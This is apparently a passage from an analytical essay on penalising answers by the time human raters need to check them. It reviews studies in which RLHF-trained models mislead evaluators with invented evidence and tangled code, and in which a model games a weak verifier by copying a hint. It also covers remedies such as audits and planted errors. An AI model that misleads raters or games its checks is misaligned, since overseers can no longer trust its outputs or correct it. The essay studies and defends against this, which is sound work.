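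*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports more mixed results for models that answer questions from supplied documents, cite them, and decline when the documents aren't enough. Prompting the models to reason first reduced the share of questions they answered by 10 to 20 points, while their citation scores rose by 5 to 25 points. That looks like narrowing, although it came from the prompt and some of the refusals were probably right. When the researchers combined reasoning with reinforcement learning, answer correctness stayed within 5 points of prompting alone, and the scores for citing and for declining appropriately improved by more than 15 points in several cases. So answers can be better supported without becoming much less correct. But a correctness score probably wouldn't show that an answer had left out a rare exception.

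A developer could measure that loss directly by extending the timing test described earlier. Experts would list the points a good answer to each question should include, mark which are exceptions, and count how many of the points appear in answers from the charged model and from the control model. They would need to count the exceptions separately, because if one point in twenty is an exception, a model could drop every exception and still cover 95% of the points.

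### Do hard-to-check claims deserve a discount?

One defence of the charge is that a claim nobody can readily check is worth less, so losing it matters less. This is partly right. Suppose the kidney warning adds 1.5 points if it is true and subtracts 4.5 if it is false, because a false warning scares people off a drug they need. An unchecked warning is then worth including only if it has more than a 75% chance of being true. At 90% it adds 0.9 points on average, and at 60% it subtracts 0.9.

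This argument justifies a discount for doubt, but the charge is based on how long a claim takes to check. It takes 2 points off the warning whether the chance is 60% or 90%. A dubious claim can be much quicker to check than a well-established fact.

The effects of training make the defence stronger. If raters can't tell true warnings from invented ones and reward both, the model gains by adding more, and the warnings won't stay 90% likely to be true. Some penalty on uncheckable claims is then needed to keep the others credible. But the warning in this example takes only ten minutes to check. The developer could check a random tenth of such claims and multiply the penalty for a false one by ten. The expected penalty would stay at 4.5 points, while the average checking time would fall to one minute and the charge to 0.2 points. The reward would be noisier, though, because most false claims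 would go unpunished and a few would lose 45 points.

How much content the charge would remove also depends on how often valuable claims are hard to check. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about a similar question, whether checking work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that it generally is. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most relevant example is academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, might take over 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. However, two committees would agree 62.5% of the time even if each accepted a quarter of papers at random. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and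 verifier’s law* makes a similar point with Sudoku, and with websites that take engineers years to build but that a user can quickly see are working.

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, disagrees, at least for buyers who aren't experts. In the comments on that post, Wentworth argues that outsourcing intellectual work usually succeeds for other reasons, either because the buyer could have done the work or because the product is standardised and other experts can tell when someone is getting it wrong. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app and could see that it was slow and buggy, but couldn't have told a competent developer from a poor one beforehand. Jonathan Paulson replies that no one person could design an iPhone or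 a modern airliner, yet companies successfully delegate such work all the time. Wentworth answers that a good leader could have done any individual piece, and that problems are the default in outsourcing but not certain.

The two positions are closer than they look. Leike accepts that some things are harder to evaluate than to make, such as a signature or an encrypted picture, and that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Leike also notes that poor products often flood the market when consumers can't judge them, as with nutritional supplements. Wentworth accepts that people can judge more as they learn more. *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a middle position, that some parts of a single research field are easier to evaluate than others.

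Wentworth seems to me to have the stronger case on missing content, since noticing that an answer lacks the kidney warning takes roughly the knowledge needed to write the warning. The objection is weaker if someone else points out the gap. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observes that confirming a bug is much easier than finding one, so a second model can search for flaws and people can confirm them. The same could work for omissions if the second model names the missing warning and quotes a case report. Leike reports that critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries, but also suggests that the people may not have been very careful to begin with.

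Even if Leike is right, a flat charge could still remove valuable work. At 0.2 points per minute, the charge for twelve hours of review would be 144 points, but a rater gives a good answer only 8. Leike's principle compares checking time with the time needed to produce the work, while the charge is weighed against the score. The principle would only help under a reward that counts the time saved, like the formula for code suggestions.

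### Keeping the exceptions

The remedies are easier to compare if the model can also add a fourth claim, a trivial warning that the tablets taste bitter. It is worth 0.1 points but takes five minutes to check, because reports of the taste conflict. A good remedy would keep the kidney warning and leave this one out. The table shows how much each claim adds to the reward at λ = 0.2, and how long a rater would need to check an answer containing every claim that raises the reward.

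| Claim | Flat charge | Coverage bonus | Avoidable time only | Warnings exempt | Warnings capped at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers blood pressure | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Usual dose | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Kidney warning | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bitter taste | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Minutes to check the answer | 3 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 13 |

The coverage bonus adds one point for each item on a list of what the answer should say, which in this example is the first three claims. It works here because an expert put the kidney warning on the list. At half an hour each, writing lists for the 76,800 questions in the long training run described earlier would take 38,400 hours, or 128 working days for the fifty raters, though the developer could reuse questions to reduce the work. Software can do the counting. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026),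 a language model receives the list of supporting facts, counts how many the citations cover, ignoring vague references, and rates how redundant or irrelevant the citations are on a scale from 0 to 3.

Rewarding coverage also distorts answers. The customer-support study used human operators' replies as the standard, and some of those replies contained facts the AI agent could not have known. When rewarded for coverage alone, the agent matched customers' intent well but made up substantially more than when rewarded for precision alone. It made up less when the reward counted only the operator claims that its own records supported. A developer using a coverage bonus would likewise have to limit the list to what the model can find out, and keep a penalty for false claims.

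Charging only for avoidable time means subtracting a baseline, the shortest check that good support could allow. The table uses assumed baselines of one minute for the first claim, eight for the kidney warning, and the full checking time for the other two. The model still gains by supporting its claims well, but the charge no longer discourages claims that aren't worth checking, so the answer includes the bitter taste. Each claim also needs its own baseline. Subtracting the average for the question, as Arora and Zanette do with length, wouldn't help, because an answer with the kidney warning would still take ten minutes longer than one without it and lose two points by comparison. Estimating a baseline for every claim takes a lot of rater time, because it requires timed checks of the same claim with different kinds of support.

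Exempting warnings from the charge protects the kidney warning but encourages a model to add minor ones. Ten trivial warnings like the one about bitter taste would add one point to the reward and 50 minutes to the check. Capping the charge at one point per warning works better here, because the kidney warning is worth more than that and the taste warning is worth less. But the charge then stops rising at five minutes, so the model gains nothing by cutting the time to check a warning from an hour to six minutes. Someone also has to decide what counts as a warning and how high the stakes must be.

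Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests changing the job instead of the pay, by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could have one model choose the claims, with no charge for checking time, and a second write the support, as in the solver-translator split. The second model would be charged but couldn't remove a claim. The rater would get the kidney warning with the best support the second model could find, and would still need at least eight minutes to check it.

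## Can an answer look cheap to check without being so?

The time a rater spends is a poor measure of the effort needed to check an answer if the rater stops too early, and a persuasive answer encourages them to do so. In the opening example, the answer that quotes its evidence takes three minutes to check and ends with 7.4 points. Suppose another answer to the same question is false but sounds so confident that the rater approves it after one minute. It gets the same 8 points and loses only 0.2 for one minute of checking, so it ends with 7.8.

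Without the charge, the two answers would tie at 8. The charge puts the false one ahead, and with β at 1, training multiplies its odds against the honest answer by e^0.4, or about 1.5. If the rater had spent the 12 minutes needed to find the error, the false answer would have scored 2, or −0.4 after the charge. Of that 8.2-point difference, 6 points come from the wrong verdict, which would distort training under any scoring system. The other 2.2 come from charging for the effort the rater spent instead of the effort needed to check the answer.

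A predictor fitted to recorded times would learn the same mistake. If a kind of answer takes 12 minutes to check properly but half the raters approve it after one minute, the average recorded time is 6.5 minutes. If training makes these answers more persuasive and 90% of raters stop early, the average falls to 2.1 minutes. The developer would see the recorded checking time fall by about two-thirds while false acceptances rose.

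### Do persuaded people stop sooner?

An answer can often, but not always, look easy to check when it isn't. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. They spent much less time on the suggestion when it matched their first choice. The short time reflected their agreement, regardless of how good the explanation was.

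*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people who checked an answer's citations tended to trust the answer less. When the citations were random, people who checked them trusted the answer no more than one without citations. The link between checking and distrust is a correlation, so doubt may have prompted the checks or resulted from them. But it implies that raters will spend the least time checking the answers they already trust.

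However, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that people responded more slowly when the explanations were extremely persuasive. An elaborate argument takes time to read, even if it is misleading, so a developer can't find the false acceptances just by looking for unusually short checks.

### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

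The best-known experiment on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), is older and used small models. The team, which included some of the researchers behind the program-repair study described earlier, trained models on two tasks and had people judge the outputs before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run the program and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

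Wen and colleagues used three training rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences from a public chatbot site. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They based this rule on a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

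Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely changed. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people approved and how long they took.

| Task and training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | Full 3 minutes, before and after |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | Full 3 minutes, before and after |
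| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 9.3 minutes, up from 9.0 |

A charge based on these times would have barely penalized the failure. At 0.2 points per minute, the trained model's programs would lose 0.06 points for the extra 18 seconds of checking, and its reading answers would lose nothing extra. The evaluators weren't careless, since they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

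Training had changed the outputs in ways that defeated ordinary checks. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. Incorrect programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

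In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF caused this. They found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never received the story. The code also cut off part of the prompt in about a third of the programming problems.

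Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. With a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the information that the original setup had left out, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading people.

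The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argued that many companies also truncate inputs, and that withholding the story simulated raters who have no time to read long sources. That defence is partly convincing for hurried raters, but the critics are right that the original paper presented its setup as standard practice.

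The rebuttal weakens the evidence that normal training produces misleading answers, but it does not affect the result that matters for measuring checking effort. When people checked the answers this training did produce, they approved many more wrong ones without spending less time on them.

### Explanations that persuade

A model doesn't need special training to give persuasive answers. The MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive AI explanations could change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares different kinds of explanation for people who couldn't easily verify the answer.

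Their participants were high school graduates judging answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or arguments for and against it.

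| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and defending explanations both raised acceptance regardless of correctness. Their figures support this for defending explanations, but with traces, people accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. People judged wrong answers most accurately when given two-sided arguments. The advantage over no explanation was about 7 points, which is about one standard error of the difference, since each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

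People were unreliable judges of what helped them. They rated the defending explanations helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged only 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't.

Even if two-sided arguments help raters, a checking charge would discourage a model from writing them. Suppose the case against an answer takes a minute to read, and the model loses 0.2 points for that minute. Whenever the case helps a rater catch an error, the model also loses the 6 points between an approved and a rejected answer. To avoid this, the developer would need to have a second model write the opposing argument and leave the time spent reading it out of the charge.

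### Charging for a verdict that stands

One fix is to charge for the time it takes to reach a verdict that later holds up. If someone finds the error in the false answer after 12 more minutes, the total becomes 13 minutes, with a charge of 2.6 points and a score of 2. The answer then ends at −0.6 instead of 7.8. This rule would also count the delayed checking seen among programmers, who often returned to code they had accepted without reading.

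But most answers are never checked again, so their first verdicts stand. The rule also doesn't distinguish a well-founded verdict from a lucky one. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a rater who approves everything after a minute is right 70% of the time, and each of those answers carries a charge of 0.2 points however long a proper check would take. The correction therefore works only if the developer chooses some answers for a second, slower check instead of waiting for complaints.

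### Auditing a few answers in depth

Suppose the developer picks answers at random for an audit, a check slow enough to expose any error, and gives an exposed answer a score of 0 with no further charge. If the audit reaches a share a of answers, the false answer earns 7.8 × (1 − a) on average. The honest answer earns 7.4 either way, provided the audit time isn't added to its charge. The false answer loses once

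a > (7.8 − 7.4) ÷ 7.8 = 0.051,

or about 5.1% of answers. For the fifty raters who score 3,600 answers a day, that means 185 audits. At 12 minutes each, they would take 37 hours, about 12% of the raters' time.

The figure is low because the honest answer in this example is easy to check. The table shows how the figure changes when the honest answer is harder to check or the penalty for exposed answers is harsher.

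| Honest alternative | Its average reward | Audits needed if exposed answers score 0 | Audits needed if they score −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes its evidence, 3 minutes to check | 7.4 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Cites three whole papers, 12 minutes | 5.6 | 28.2% | 7.9% |
| Serious attempt at a hard question, right half the time, 12 minutes | 2.6 | 66.7% | 18.7% |

Audits are therefore needed most on hard questions, where honest answers lose the most points to the charge. Raising λ also increases the need for audits. At 1 point per minute, the persuasive answer scores 7 after the charge and the quoting answer scores 5, so the developer would have to audit 28.6% of answers instead of 5.1%. The harsher penalty reduces the number of audits needed, but it also applies to honest mistakes that a rater happened to approve, which could make the model reluctant to attempt hard questions.

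These shares assume that an audit always finds the error. If auditors caught only 41% of errors, as Irons and colleagues' participants did with AI explanations, the developer would have to audit 12.5% of answers even in the easiest case. Auditors should work from the sources rather than the answer's own explanation, and should not know how long the first rater took.

Audits also measure checking cost directly, and the developer can use them to correct the charge. If the audit reaches one answer in ten, the developer can charge each audited answer for

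observed time + (audit time − observed time) ÷ 0.1

and every other answer for its observed time. An answer that raters approve after one minute but that takes 12 minutes to audit is charged for 111 minutes when audited and for one minute otherwise, which averages 12. The average is right, but a charge of 22.2 points on one answer in ten would make training very noisy. A steadier method is to fit the predictor only to audit times and apply its estimates to every answer.

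### What the training record cannot show

A developer can't always avoid audits by studying the verdicts more closely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. If the check accepts some wrong answers, everything recorded in training, including the answers, the verdicts and the model's own probabilities, looks exactly as it would if all the accepted answers were right. No analysis of that record alone can distinguish the two cases.

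Rising acceptance can hide falling accuracy. If acceptance rises from 60% to 64% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 50% to 55%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 30% to 28.8%. Wrong answers contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so an increase in that share can lead to further increases. In one simulation, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It improved and then declined when 30% were wrong at the start, and declined from the beginning when half were.

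Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with those two right and the others wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but 2.2% were correct.

Their remedy is to audit accepted answers. When an audit finds an error, training lowers the probability of such answers, but the method removes the part of that update that would slow the rise in acceptance. Any probability the wrong answers lose then goes to correct ones. With every accepted answer audited, 97.2% of answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when a quarter were audited.

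The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, that its standard doesn't change during training, and that the audits are accurate and cover the errors the model makes. Human raters violate the first two assumptions, and auditors may violate the third. The theory also leaves out how long raters take to reach a verdict. These times would help only if they differed when raters accepted wrong answers, and the averages in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed almost no difference. The experiment doesn't test the 5.1% figure either, since its lowest audit rate was 25% and its verifier imposed no charge.

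### Planted errors

Audits reveal the errors a model makes, while planted errors reveal how a rater checks. Suppose a rater does a full check on a share c of answers and approves the rest after s minutes. If a full check always finds a planted error, the share of planted errors the rater catches is an estimate of c, and

time for a full check = (average recorded time − (1 − c) × s) ÷ c.

If a rater catches half the planted errors, approves the rest after one minute and averages 6.5 minutes per answer, a full check would take that rater 12 minutes. With 50 planted errors, the estimate of c, the share caught, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the corrected time would be rough for any one rater but useful for a group.

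*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) requires golden questions to have highly certain answers and to look like the ordinary questions. In its experiments, these questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks in surveys. In its theory, a company learns slowly from testing people who know they may be tested. The test improves at a rate of about 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions the company examines, so going from 25 questions to 100 makes it only about 2.4 times as precise.

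The harder requirement is making planted errors look like ordinary answers, because a model under training may make errors more convincing than any the developer thinks to plant. Wen and colleagues found a related problem with a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. A developer can narrow the gap between planted and real errors by planting errors that audits have found in the current model's answers, or errors from a sneaky prover trained alongside it, and replacing them as the model changes.

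### What raters gain from working fast or slowly

The way a developer pays raters can affect their recorded checking times. At $2 per answer, a rater who spends 12 minutes on each earns $10 an hour, and one who approves everything after a minute earns $120. If a rater values their time at $24 an hour, skipping the check saves 11 minutes, worth $4.40. With planted errors in 5% of the answers, the developer would have to deduct more than $88 for each missed error to make skipping unprofitable.

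Paying raters by the hour removes the temptation to rush, but it lets them work slowly or leave the clock running. Adding two minutes to every check would do no harm, since training responds to differences between answers. Stretching every check to at least five minutes does harm, because answers that take one minute and three minutes to check then carry the same charge. Raters who know how the developer uses their times can also favour an answer they like by checking it quickly.

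Accuracy bonuses help only if raters can find the errors. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, but their evaluators still approved most of the wrong answers after the model was trained. A developer would probably do better to pay raters by the hour, give a bonus for catching planted errors, and not tie pay to speed. Raters could also form their own view before seeing the model's answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to abandon it for the AI's suggestion, though this would protect wrong first choices as well as right ones.
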